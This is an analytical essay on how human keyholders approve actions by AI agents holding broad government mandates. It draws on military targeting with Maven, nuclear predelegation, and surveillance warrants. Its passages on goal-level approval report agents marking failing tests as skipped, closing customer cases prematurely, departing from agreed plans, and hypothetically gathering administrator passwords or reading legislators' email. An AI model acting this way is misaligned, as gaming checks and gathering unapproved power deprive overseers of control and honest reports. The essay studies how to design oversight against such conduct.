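If 60 of the 6,000 hard-to-reverse actions in a 30-day term were improper, three alert and independent keyholders would let seven or eight through. Three tired keyholders, each with a 10% chance of catching an improper action, would let about 44 through, or 54 if they always relied on the same summary.

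Keyholders may also pay less attention because they know others are checking. Three reviewers who each catch 20 percent of bad actions together catch 49 percent, slightly fewer than one reviewer who catches half. Adding signatures can therefore weaken a check if each signer relies on the others to catch bad actions.

Giving each keyholder a veto also increases the number of mistaken refusals. If each keyholder wrongly refuses 3 percent of good actions, independently of the others, about 9 percent of them will receive at least one veto, or roughly 17 of the 200 hard-to-reverse actions a day. Operators who keep losing useful work this way will press for looser rules.

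Making sure that keyholders are independent and reliably catch dangerous requests should come before adding more of them. Each keyholder could have its own analysts, its own access to the original logs, and an AI model from a different developer to summarise those logs. Reviewers could work short shifts and receive occasional fake dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did, so that the keyholder can measure how often they catch such requests instead of guessing.

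### A thousand targets in a day

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, humans approved strikes at a much higher rate than in earlier wars. American forces used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by the data company Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes this as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven.

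Maven combines data from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted communications and documents. Image-recognition models mark possible targets with yellow boxes on a user's screen. The user can select a target, compare the aircraft or missiles available to attack it, order the strike and watch the result in the same program. Staff previously had to move this information among eight or nine systems.

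Large language models such as Anthropic's Claude added further automation. According to press reports relayed by The Decoder, the system suggested hundreds of targets with coordinates, ranked them by importance, recommended weapons and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. Another article in The Decoder says the system suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. If one system proposes a target, ranks it and assesses whether attacking it is lawful, the officer who reads the results does not have three independent assessments.

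Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, wrote that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). In army exercises with Maven, about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Maven's developers ultimately aimed to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, according to a 2024 study quoted in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*.

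The 86-second figure is the average gap between targets. It does not limit each review to 86 seconds, because many people can review targets at the same time, often days in advance. At five minutes per target, 11 reviewers could check 1,000 targets in one working day, so the volume of strikes did not by itself make careful review impossible. The pace also fell to an average of about one target every four minutes over the first 38 days, based on the White House total of 13,000 reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

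Maven could make reviews better. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who led the original project, said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If software gathers the data, analysts could spend longer analysing each target. But commanders can also use the time saved to attack more targets, and the tenfold increase suggests that they mostly did so in Iran.

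Several observers doubt that review has kept up. Defense One (2026) argued in March that the Pentagon's push to deploy AI faster threatened to overwhelm planners' ability to validate data. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, quoted by Klare, worries that approval could become "a mere formality" because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no sign that early military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia.

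### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

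The basic error seems to have been an outdated target record. The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and satellite images from 2013 show them together. By 2016 a fence separated the two and the school had its own entrance (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)), but American targeting records still listed the site as military. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database. According to The Decoder, staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database.

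Accounts differ on how much AI contributed. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former officials and people familiar with the campaign, who said that the compound was probably on a target list people had compiled over decades, and that human reviewers would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack. Without older images to compare, the reviewers had little reason to doubt the record. Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made this mistake, since even an internet search could have found the school.

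Klare considers the AI's role unclear. He cites officials who told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. He also cites a preliminary assessment by Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, that the site had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Both accounts can be true. People may have left a false entry in a database, and software may then have copied it into a list that looked up to date.

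In July, CNN reported that senior commanders had also bypassed alerts in the targeting platform to re-verify old intelligence. *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (Cohen) quotes sources who said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that it contributed directly to the strike. If so, people with the authority to approve strikes ignored a correct warning from the software.

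The Pentagon's investigation might settle the matter, but it was still unpublished in late October, although investigators had reportedly submitted a first version in April. Cohen's sources said the military had not ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace it. The retired general David Petraeus said in October he believed a person had made the final decision. That seems likely, but it doesn't show what the person knew or how much they relied on Maven.

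Human approval did not prevent the strike, whatever the AI's part in it, and more approvals of the same kind would probably not have helped. The reviewers all relied on a record that omitted the school, so their judgements were not independent, and p in the veto formula was close to zero for each of them. A single analyst with recent images, or a rule against approving any target with an unresolved alert, would have been more useful than several extra approvals.

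Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The new tools could strengthen the checks if they use sources outside the target database, but if they rely on the same database, they could reproduce its errors and make them seem more certain.

### Authority delegated in advance

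Nuclear war provides the strongest historical case for approving some actions in advance. In the 1950s a surprise attack could have killed the president or cut his communications before he could respond. If every use of a nuclear weapon had required his personal order, the Soviet Union might have prevented retaliation by striking Washington first.

President Dwight Eisenhower gave commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in specified emergencies, a practice called predelegation. In 1956 he approved using the weapons for air defence. In May 1957 he approved a wider authorization for a few senior commanders, who received detailed instructions by the end of 1959.

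The instructions contained several safeguards. A commander could act only when there was clearly no time to get a decision from the president or a successor. The attack had to be on the United States itself or a major assault on its forces abroad. Using the weapons on an ally's territory remained subject to any agreement with that ally. Eisenhower worried about a subordinate starting a war by mistake and went through the wording closely with his advisers.

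No commander ever used the authority, but its history shows how such safeguards weaken. The commander who wanted to act would also decide whether the president was out of reach. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command in the Pacific for the RAND Corporation, found that commanders there had passed similar authority down to subordinates, even though radio links in the region often failed. The arrangement was also secret, so the public and most of Congress could not object to it.

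The instructions also went out of date. In October 1968 advisers told President Lyndon Johnson that the instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if he was dead or missing after an attack, even if the attack was conventional or accidental. Johnson narrowed them, but for years before that an emergency could have triggered a response that the sitting president would not have chosen.

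Government networks raise a similar problem on a smaller scale. If agents need consent before they can block an attack, an attacker can disable the defence by flooding the reviewers with requests or cutting their connection. This strengthens the case for approving some urgent defensive actions in advance.

However, Eisenhower's test would be too loose for these agents, which act in seconds and could nearly always judge an 11-minute wait too long. The mandate should instead define the emergency by events that someone can check, such as malicious software spreading to 20 machines within ten minutes. It should also exclude any action that reaches outside the government's networks. Otherwise, an attacker who cut the reviewers' connection might provoke the agents into damaging a third party's computers, and no keyholder could stop them.

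### What per-action consent still provides

Per-action consent has purposes besides detecting dangerous requests, so tired people's poor detection of them may not be reason enough to replace it with automated checks.

Each request also creates a record of who approved what and on what evidence. Historians had to reconstruct what Truman knew about the second bomb dropped under the July 1945 order. If he had signed a separate approval for each bomb, they would have much less to argue about. But a record is useful only if outsiders can read it. More than four months after Minab, two dozen Democratic senators were still asking for the investigation's findings.

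The wait for approval also gives people time to learn something new, as the wait for a third atomic bomb did for Truman. Marshall's requirement of express authority added almost no burden, because there were so few bombs. The 200 hard-to-reverse actions in the network example are more like that case than like the full 2 million actions. Most of them, such as wiping the only copy of some records, could wait an hour with little harm.

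Per-action consent also restores some of the human check lost when AI agents replace employees, because reviewers can refuse to sign for an unlawful act or tell someone else about it. In the network example, a few reviewers would be far fewer than the 50,000 employees who might have objected, but still better than having nobody who can refuse.

Even weak reviewers have a reasonable chance of exposing a sustained abuse of power. Suppose the operators want to use the agents against opposition politicians, and this takes ten separate improper actions. Three independent keyholders who each notice only 10 percent of improper actions will stop a given action 27 percent of the time. The chance that they stop at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.729¹⁰, or about 96 percent. If all three rely on the same summary, so that they notice or miss each action together, that chance falls to about 65 percent, assuming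 they still have a separate 10 percent chance of noticing each action.

These figures assume that reviewers do not get used to the improper actions, but a patient operator could make such requests look routine. The figures also matter only if one refusal leads the keyholders to re-examine what they have already approved. A rule requiring this re-examination would make each reviewer's veto much stronger, since refusing the tenth request would also put the nine earlier approvals at risk.

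## Approving the goal, the plan or the act

Keyholders may find it too risky to approve a goal like "defend government networks" and too slow to approve every command. They can instead approve something in between, such as a plan or a type of action.

### Five levels of consent

Suppose an intruder has infected 40 servers at the tax ministry and copied taxpayers' records to a rented machine abroad. The keyholders could approve the response at any of five levels. A goal is an outcome to achieve. A plan is an ordered set of steps for one job. An action class is a group of similar actions, wherever they happen. A target is the machine, account or person that an agent acts on. A single act is one command.

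The table assumes that the operators submit ten plans a day and that the agents need to act on 500 new outside machines a day.

| Level | Example | What the keyholders see | What they cannot see | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Defend government networks against attack | The purpose | Methods, targets and side effects | One each term |
| Plan | Watch the intruder for two days, back up the 40 servers, then wipe and reinstall them on Saturday night | The steps, their order and the reasons for them | Plans the system rejected, and what agents will do if a step fails | 10 a day |
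| Action class | Disconnect a government computer for up to 24 hours | The method and its usual effects | Which computers, and who depends on them | A few a month |
| Target | The rented machine that holds the stolen records | The machine's owner and the evidence against it | What the agents will do to it | 500 a day |
| Single act | Delete the stolen records from that machine now | One command and its likely effect | How it combines with other acts | 200 a day if hard to reverse, 2 million for all |

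Keyholders sometimes see less of what an operation will do when they approve each act than when they approve the plan. Someone who approves 40 disconnections one at a time may never notice that together they close the tax ministry in the week when returns are due, which would be obvious to anyone who read the plan.

A mandate can also combine levels. In the rewritten network mandate, clause 1 approves a goal, clause 2 approves several action classes, and clauses 3 and 4 limit the targets.

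### The case for approving only the goal

One defence of approving only the goal comes from American constitutional law. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine Congress may pass some of that power to an agency only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide its use. In *Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) concluded that this rule would not stop agencies from letting machine-learning systems issue regulations. A machine-learning system needs an objective function, which is a mathematical statement of what it should maximise. Coglianese and Lehr argue that such a precise, measurable goal must be enough, since courts have accepted goals as vague as acting in the "public interest".

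Courts have been hostile to laws that hand public power to private companies, because companies have interests of their own. Coglianese and Lehr reply that an algorithm has no self-interest and pursues whatever officials specify. Officials can also reject its choices, change its specification or "pull the plug". They concede that nobody could practically do this in real time when a system works fast, but officials could still change or disable it afterwards. In a short version for Oxford Law Blogs (2017), they add that the government could always disclose the basic terms of the objective.

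This argument applies to systems with much narrower authority than an AGI with a broad mandate. In their account of automated rulemaking, officials write the candidate rules and the algorithm picks the one that scores best, so people have approved a set of options as well as a goal. An AGI would come up with the options itself. A goal like "defend government networks" also can't be computed, so it lacks the precision the argument relies on. Even if a law giving an AGI such a mandate satisfied the Constitution, it could still be unwise.

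The law has also changed since 2017. Coglianese and Lehr expected courts to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024. Bull (2025), in *Statutory Delegations and Detailed Instructions*, notes that many people think the Court might start to demand more detail from Congress. So far the Court has not done so, and in June 2025 it kept the old test and upheld a broad delegation by six votes to three.

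Armies approve goals for a more practical reason. Under mission command, which grew out of nineteenth-century Prussian practice, an order states what a unit should achieve and why, and the officer on the spot decides how. Plans tend to break down once fighting starts, when the officer usually knows more than headquarters and may have lost contact with it. An AGI that knows more about a network than any keyholder would be in a similar position to that officer.

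US Army doctrine lists competence, mutual trust and shared understanding among the principles of mission command. A colonel who orders a captain to hold a bridge doesn't need to forbid burning down the nearby village, because both have had similar training and answer to the same laws. The order also comes with boundaries and rules of engagement, and senior commanders keep some weapons under their own control. Armies therefore approve a goal together with limits on the means. AI agents might earn comparable trust over time, but the keyholders would first need to see evidence about the agents' judgement.

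### Means that nobody approved

The main objection to approving only the goal is that very different actions can achieve it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to prepare a report from approved records. The assistant can process the records locally or send them to an outside service. Both methods produce the report, but the second discloses the records to someone else, and permission for one method need not cover the other. So a successful result does not prove that the agent stayed within its authority.

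Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes an extreme case of the problem, an imaginary machine that resets time until a chosen outcome occurs. The machine has a button for users who regret their wish, and it is set to make any outcome in which someone presses the button extremely unlikely. As the user reaches for the button, a burning beam kills them. Because the user never presses it, the machine has met its specification. The example is uncomfortable for keyholders because the safeguard became another obstacle for the machine to avoid.

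That machine understands nothing about what people want. Current AI models usually understand it quite well, but they still find unwelcome shortcuts. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 6,623 reports of agents handling a task in ways their users had not expected. One user asked an agent to make failing software tests pass, and it marked the tests to be skipped. Another judged an agent by how fast it resolved customers' problems, and it began closing cases before the customers had confirmed that anything was fixed.

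More capable systems might find means that are harder to spot, and some means shift power whatever the goal is. Data, money and access to other systems help with almost any task. Agents that defend government networks would work better with administrator passwords for every ministry and the right to scan all official email, including the legislature's. Each step would serve the approved goal, but the executive could gain the ability to read the messages of the legislators who decide whether to renew the mandate.

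Defenders of goal-level approval can answer that the keyholders should write such limits into the goal, for example "defend government networks without reading legislators' email". This is sensible, but keyholders who do it are starting to approve the means as well as the goal.

### Genies, sovereigns and predicted approval

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a similar choice between two kinds of advanced AI. A "genie" carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A "sovereign" has an "open-ended mandate" to pursue broad and possibly very long-range objectives. An AGI told to "defend national security" would be a sovereign, while one that waits for orders about each incident would be closer to a genie.

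Bostrom doubted that the difference between a genie, which carries out one command at a time, and a sovereign, which pursues open-ended goals, offers much protection. According to *Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace's notes for a reading group on his book, he thought the line between them was fine and that each could do more or less what the other does. A command such as "end cyberattacks on this country" would take a genie years to carry out. Either kind could describe its actions in advance, so previews are not an advantage specific to genies. It is also not obvious which is safer, partly because a genie depends so heavily on the person who commands it.

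Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* treats the distinction as more valuable, provided each task is limited in space, time and effort. A system with a bounded task can ask its user questions along the way and needs less power than a sovereign. But the article warns of "ongoing moral hazard", because whoever gives the orders can misuse the system at any time. Joint consent would reduce that danger, since no keyholder could give an order alone.

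In 2014, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different arrangement, the approval-directed agent. Such an agent predicts how highly an overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating, rather than the one that best achieves some distant goal. Christiano hoped that such an agent would fail more gently than one with a slightly wrong goal. If the overseer rated actions carelessly, for instance, the agent would do mediocre work but would have no reason to fight its overseer.

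Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this in the comments on Arbital's article. Christiano imagined a genie that consults a person only occasionally and otherwise acts on a prediction of what the person would say. In his view, it would fail catastrophically only if the prediction was wrong or if a genie that always asked would have failed too. Asking every time would soon become impractical. Yudkowsky objected that an agent searching for actions people approve of might find one they approve of by mistake, which could kill them. Christiano replied that nobody should build a system that optimises its plans to avoid objections.

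It is hard to say whether approval-directed agents escape this problem. IssaRice, in *Possibility of act-based agents*, collects several doubts, including the point that an agent which maximises approval is still maximising a score. *MONA*, a training method that researchers published in January 2025, tackles a narrower version of it. Ordinary training can reward an agent for an early step because of a payoff much later, so the agent may learn a long strategy that nobody understands. Under *MONA* (2025), the reward for a step is

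r = rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is the immediate result and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. The training optimises each step for this sum alone. If an agent quietly creates a spare administrator account on Monday and uses it to score well on Friday, Monday's step earns nothing from Friday's success unless the overseer thought the account was a good idea. The agent can still exploit an overseer's mistake about a single step, but the paper considers that an easier problem.

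Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, returned to Christiano's idea in *Act-based approval-directed agents for IDA skeptics* (2026). He still sees promise in it, but doubts that real people could do the approving. An AI might consider billions or trillions of internal plans, and these may use concepts that no person can interpret. A learned imitation of the overseer could keep up, but it might differ from the real person in ways that matter. It would also know no more than the overseer, so it could not judge an idea from a field of science the overseer has never heard of.

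A simpler problem for a government is that an agent can correctly predict that all three keyholders would say yes when none of them has approved the action. The keyholders learn nothing about the action, leave no record of a decision and have no chance to change their minds. Agents could still use predicted approval as a filter, dropping any action they expect a keyholder to refuse and asking for real consent wherever the mandate requires it.

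### Whether keyholders can judge a plan

Developers already use plan approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes ACE, a research system that replaces step-by-step approval requests with one decision about an abstract plan. Devin, a commercial programming agent, asks for approval of its plan and asks again when it submits the finished code.

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) gives a more detailed example from a laboratory where an AI agent runs experiments. Before a series of experiments starts, a panel shows the scientist the objective, the method, the samples the agent may use, and a limit on injections into the instrument. Software has already checked that the instrument can run the method. The scientist approves the series once, and the software then checks every step against the approved plan without requiring further approval.

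Users may also pay more attention to plans than to commands, since Claude Code's users reject its plans far more often than its permission requests. But many of those rejections may be a matter of taste, and the rejection rate does not measure how often users would notice a dangerous plan.

Plan approval could save a lot of reviewing time. Suppose the ten daily plans in the network example cover all 200 hard-to-reverse actions, and half the plans change enough to need a second approval. The keyholders would receive 15 requests a day. The 25 reviewers, who could spend an hour on each action, would have about 13 hours for each request.

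Those hours help only if the reviewers can understand what they read. The laboratory plan is easy to check because it consists of samples, numbers and a known method. A more capable system might write a plan whose reasoning nobody on the keyholders' staff can follow. Grace also argues in *Superintelligence 15* that a preview has to leave out most of the details, so the system must know which ones would bother people. If it is wrong about their values and does not know how, it will probably leave those details out.

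The way a system chooses which plan to submit can also mislead reviewers, even if it has no wish to deceive them. Suppose it drafts 1,000 plans and submits the one it expects the keyholders to like best. Let v be a plan's real value and e the keyholders' error in judging it, where both follow normal distributions around zero and are independent. The keyholders see only the apparent value, s = v + e. The expected real value of a plan that looks as good as s is

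s × σᵥ² / (σᵥ² + σₑ²),

where σᵥ and σₑ are the standard deviations of v and e. If the keyholders' errors vary as much as the plans' real quality, half of the winning plan's apparent value is an illusion. If the errors vary three times as much, nine tenths of it is. Drafting more plans makes the winner look better but does not change those fractions.

Keyholders can check some things about a plan without following the reasoning behind it. They could require every plan to list the machines it affects, the data agents will read, any new permissions, the steps that can't be undone and the last point at which operators can stop. Reviewers could also ask a model from another developer to find the plan's weaknesses and propose an alternative. They would then know the most that the agents may do under the plan, though not whether it is the best one available.

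### When a departure needs fresh consent

Approving a plan achieves little if the agents then do something else. Of the complaints about agent failures that Mittal and colleagues collected, 11.5 percent involved an agent departing from an agreed plan or from the course its user expected. Another 4.2 percent involved an agent taking a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking. These are shares of complaints, so they do not show how often agents depart from plans. Complaints about agents failing to follow instructions or plans fell from about 31 to 21 percent of the total between January 2025 and June 2026, which suggests that models are improving.

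A few users complained of the opposite fault, with 35 reports of agents that failed to adapt when circumstances changed. Banning all departures from the plan would encourage that fault, so a mandate has to specify which changes matter, as in these examples for the tax ministry plan.

| What happens | What the agents should do |
|---|---|
| A different program can make the same backups faster | Use it and record the change |
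| They find a 41st infected server | Disconnect it under the existing action class, but ask before wiping it |
| The intruder starts deleting files a day early | Disconnect the servers at once and tell the keyholders |
| Backups fail on three servers | Ask before wiping those three |
| They need an administrator password for the finance ministry | Ask, because the plan did not include that access |
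| The intruder turns out to be a tester whom the ministry hired | Stop, because the reason for the plan has gone |

In general, a change should need fresh consent if it adds a target, method or permission, removes a safeguard, makes the result harder to undo, or contradicts a fact on which the approval rested. A check for unapproved actions alone can miss some of these changes. For example, suppose agents have approval to wipe 40 servers on a given night, and the backups for three of them fail beforehand. The agents would still take only approved actions, but wiping those three servers would now destroy the only copy of their data.

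AI monitors could help find such changes, but *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that they miss many. In one test, the researchers altered five documented behaviours in each of a set of programs while keeping the existing software tests passing. One alteration replaced a scoring rule that required exact answers with one that accepted similar answers. None of the eight AI models that looked for these changes scored above 0.73 out of 1 on any of three measures, even with a tool that organised the evidence for them. Stronger models now exist and might do better. People are not an obvious alternative, since the 73 experienced users whom Mittal and colleagues surveyed thought the most severe failures were also the hardest to notice.

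Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, draw the line more formally by defining a "delegation envelope", a set of actions that an institution approves in advance. An action falls inside the envelope if it meets four conditions, which concern the meaning of the task, the evidence, the method and the agent's authority. The agent acts inside the envelope, asks at the boundary, and must escalate or do nothing outside it. Their example is an agent that may rebook a domestic flight in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than $200.

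An agent often cannot be sure that an action meets all four conditions. Armesto and Kolb therefore let it act only if

Pr(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(R),

where R is the severity of the action and the threshold α never falls as R rises. The keyholders might demand 90 percent confidence before an agent disconnects a computer and 99.9 percent before it deletes data. This is a reasonable design if the agent's confidence is accurate, but an overconfident agent would ask too rarely, and would do so most dangerously when the stakes were high.

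If agents compare each amended plan only with the previous version, twenty minor amendments could add up to a plan that the keyholders would have rejected. Agents should instead compare each amended plan with the version that the keyholders approved. Forethought would also require more approvers for larger changes of strategy.

Approvals can also remain in force after the plan changes. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may keep working on a task after the agent that assigned it has changed course, or may repeat a step because it never learned that the first attempt succeeded. With 10,000 agents, the operators would have to make sure that changing the plan cancels every task still waiting under the old one.

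### Asking more often when actions are harder to undo

Many designers of AI agents decide when an agent should ask for approval by how easily someone could undo the action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has an agent escalate if an action is irreversible, costs more than a set budget or has too low a chance of success. If the same test of reversibility applied to all five levels, approval of the goal would cover reading logs, and approval of an action class would cover disconnecting a computer. An agent would need an approved plan and target before probing an outside machine, and consent for the specific act before wiping the only copy of some records.

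This rule works fairly well in the network example because it concentrates attention on 200 of the 2 million actions. But it fails in several kinds of cases.

Some reversible actions change what an agent can do next. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, lets AI agents edit files in a user's project folders without asking, but always requires them to ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory. A small edit there could change the agent's own permissions. Someone could quickly undo the edit, but not what the agent had done in the meantime.

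The rule should treat reading personal data or the keyholders' own communications as irreversible, even though reading leaves no changed files to restore. Once an agent has read a journalist's messages, nobody can make the government forget what it has learned.

The rule also applies to one action at a time. As Armesto and Kolb note, an institution may let someone draft payments and approve payments, but not do both for the same payment. In the network example, an agent can block one internet address and unblock it later with little harm. If agents block 50,000 addresses on election day, they might cut a whole region off from the website where people look up their polling stations, and unblocking the addresses the next day would be too late for the vote.

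An action that is easy to reverse can also cause lasting harm. The ambulance server can be reconnected after six hours, but harm to a patient in that time may be permanent. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) addresses this by sorting actions by possible damage as well as reversibility. Sorting by damage also helps keep trivial irreversible actions, such as deleting temporary files or sending a routine email, out of the keyholders' queue. The paper warns that categories which are too broad will block safe actions, while very fine ones become a burden to maintain.

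Waiting can also cause irreversible harm, because someone may copy the stolen tax records while the keyholders deliberate. A rule based only on whether an action can be undone will always favour delay. The keyholders would have to decide before such an emergency which harm they would rather risk.

A better rule would consider how hard an action is to undo, how much it could harm other people, and how much power it gives the agents and their operators, then set the level of consent by the most serious of the three. It would also assess similar actions together. The keyholders should approve the categories of action, because an agent that decides which of its own actions are reversible also decides when it has to ask for consent.

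## Where surveillance, covert action and strike rules place approval

Four existing systems place approval at different points between a general aim and a single act: American foreign-intelligence surveillance, British surveillance warrants, American covert action, and American drone strikes outside war zones. Much of the record is secret, but each system has run long enough to show some of its weak points.

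### American surveillance: approving a target or a procedure

Under the original Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, the government generally needs a separate court order for each target it wants to monitor inside the United States. A judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that the target uses, or is about to use, the phone line, account or building to be monitored. An order against an American lasts up to 90 days, and some others last up to a year. In an emergency, the attorney general can start surveillance without an order but must apply for one within seven days.

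In 2025 the court issued 278 of these orders, covering about 606 targets, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. The judges review surveillance methods as well as targets. In January 2025 the court refused a request to use a classified technique because the government had not shown that a foreign power or its agent was using each place to be monitored.

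Under Section 702, which covers foreigners abroad, the court approves procedures instead of individual targets. Once a year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the court certifications describing the kinds of information the agencies want, along with the procedures for choosing targets, searching the data and protecting information about Americans. The court can approve a certification for up to a year. There are now four, covering foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and drug trafficking.

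Analysts then choose the targets. An analyst must have good reason to believe that each target is a foreigner abroad who is likely to have or communicate information on one of the four subjects, and must record the facts behind that judgement. If a known target opens a new email account, an analyst can add it without going back to the court.

The agencies had about 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025, up from 291,824 the year before. HSToday's *ODNI Releases Annual Transparency Report on Use of National Security Authorities* lists 129,080 Section 702 targets and 1,437 individual orders for 2017. Since then, the number of Section 702 targets has nearly tripled, while the number of individual orders has fallen by about four fifths. Renewals count as new orders, so the number of people under individual orders may have fallen less.

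At its 2025 rate of 606 targets a year, the court would need 577 years to review 349,823 targets individually. This is a practical problem because, with the lapse of Section 702, the government will generally have only individual orders once the court's last approval expires in March 2027. Many current targets would probably not qualify for such orders, since a foreigner can have useful information without being an agent of a foreign power.

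The main check on the analysts comes afterwards, when Justice Department lawyers review every targeting decision the NSA makes. The government reports the errors they find to the court and Congress. From mid-2021 to late 2024, the NSA complied with its targeting procedures at least 99.82 percent of the time, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). The board's staff wrote the report, and the board, which lacked a quorum, did not vote on it. An error rate of 0.18 percent would mean about 630 incidents among 349,823 targets, though some would involve late paperwork rather than targeting the wrong person. The rate covers only the errors that reviewers found, and it measures compliance with procedures that are much looser than the test a judge applies to an individual order.

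The court does use its power over the procedures. On 20 February 2025 it refused the first version of the drug-trafficking package. The law allows agencies to keep and share information about Americans as foreign intelligence only if it is necessary to counter the threat, and the NSA and CIA procedures did not state this limit. The agencies rewrote them, and the court approved the package 48 days later. It also required quarterly statistics and random samples of the agencies' searches for Americans' information. The refusal changed the rules for every later search under that certification, which refusing a single target could not have done.

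Congress can also change a limit that a court enforces. In 2022 the court ruled that a company ordered to help with surveillance did not fit the law's definition of a communications provider. An appeals court agreed, and in 2024 Congress widened the definition. The Justice Department promised to apply the new wording only to the type of company in that case, and it says it has done so, but the statute allows broader use.

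### Searches inside an approved programme

Section 702 requires separate consent for one kind of action, an FBI search of the raw data for an American's communications. An FBI supervisor or lawyer must approve each search beforehand, with no judge involved, and the Justice Department must audit it within 180 days. Between April and November 2024, 98.5 percent of these searches complied with the rules.

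The government told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that paperwork, audit fatigue and fear of punishment for mistakes may be discouraging FBI staff from useful searches. But searches involving politicians, journalists, religious groups and other sensitive subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, so the rules have not discouraged every kind of search.

These rules apply only to what counts as a search. An FBI tool called the Advanced Filter Function let users pick a case file or account from a menu and read the communications of people in contact with foreign targets. The Justice Department found that the tool ran new searches of the raw data instead of sorting earlier results, and that the government didn't have the records to tell whether those searches had been proper. The FBI then switched the tool off.

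When the court renewed the programme in March 2026, the judge objected to filtering tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). The same problem could arise with AI agents if the rules require consent for a "search" and a new software feature does the same work under another name, perhaps without anyone intending to avoid them.

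### Britain's double lock

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 comes closest of the four systems to joint consent. A minister must decide that an interception warrant is necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, must approve that decision before the warrant takes effect. The minister can ask the chief commissioner to reconsider a refusal but cannot overrule it. The same two-approval rule, known as the double lock, covers hacking into phones and computers ("equipment interference" in the Act), although a chief constable usually takes the minister's place for police hacking. Most warrants last six months, and renewal requires both approvals again.

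The independence of the second approval depends partly on the legal test. The commissioner reviews the minister's reasons using the principles that courts apply in judicial review. Critics of the bill feared that commissioners would therefore reject only irrational decisions, but the commissioners said in 2018 that they would properly consider necessity and proportionality. However, like the minister, they mostly see the case that the applying agency has prepared.

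British bulk warrants let the intelligence agencies collect communications or data on a large scale. A bulk interception warrant must list the operational purposes for which analysts may examine the material. A minister approves each purpose on the agencies' central list and may not accept one as general as "national security". A parliamentary committee receives the list every three months, but the public cannot see it. A minister and a commissioner must both approve adding a purpose to a warrant. British law therefore rules out the kind of wording a broad AI mandate might use, at least for bulk interception.

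Analysts then choose what to examine without a new warrant for each search. But an agency needs a separate warrant, with both approvals, to select for examination the content of communications of people known to be in the British Islands. Commissioners approved 104 of these warrants for intercepted material in 2024. The FBI needs only internal approval for the nearest equivalent, so people at home have much stronger protection in Britain.

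The double lock is weaker when a targeted warrant changes. Some interception warrants cover a group, such as the members of a gang, and a senior official acting for the minister can add people to them. The commissioner must be told about the change but does not have to approve it, except in certain cases involving legislators or legal privilege. The agency itself can add a new phone number for someone the warrant already covers. This flexibility makes sense when suspects change phones every week. But if a warrant starts with five people and officials add twenty, the commissioner has approved only five of the 25 targets.

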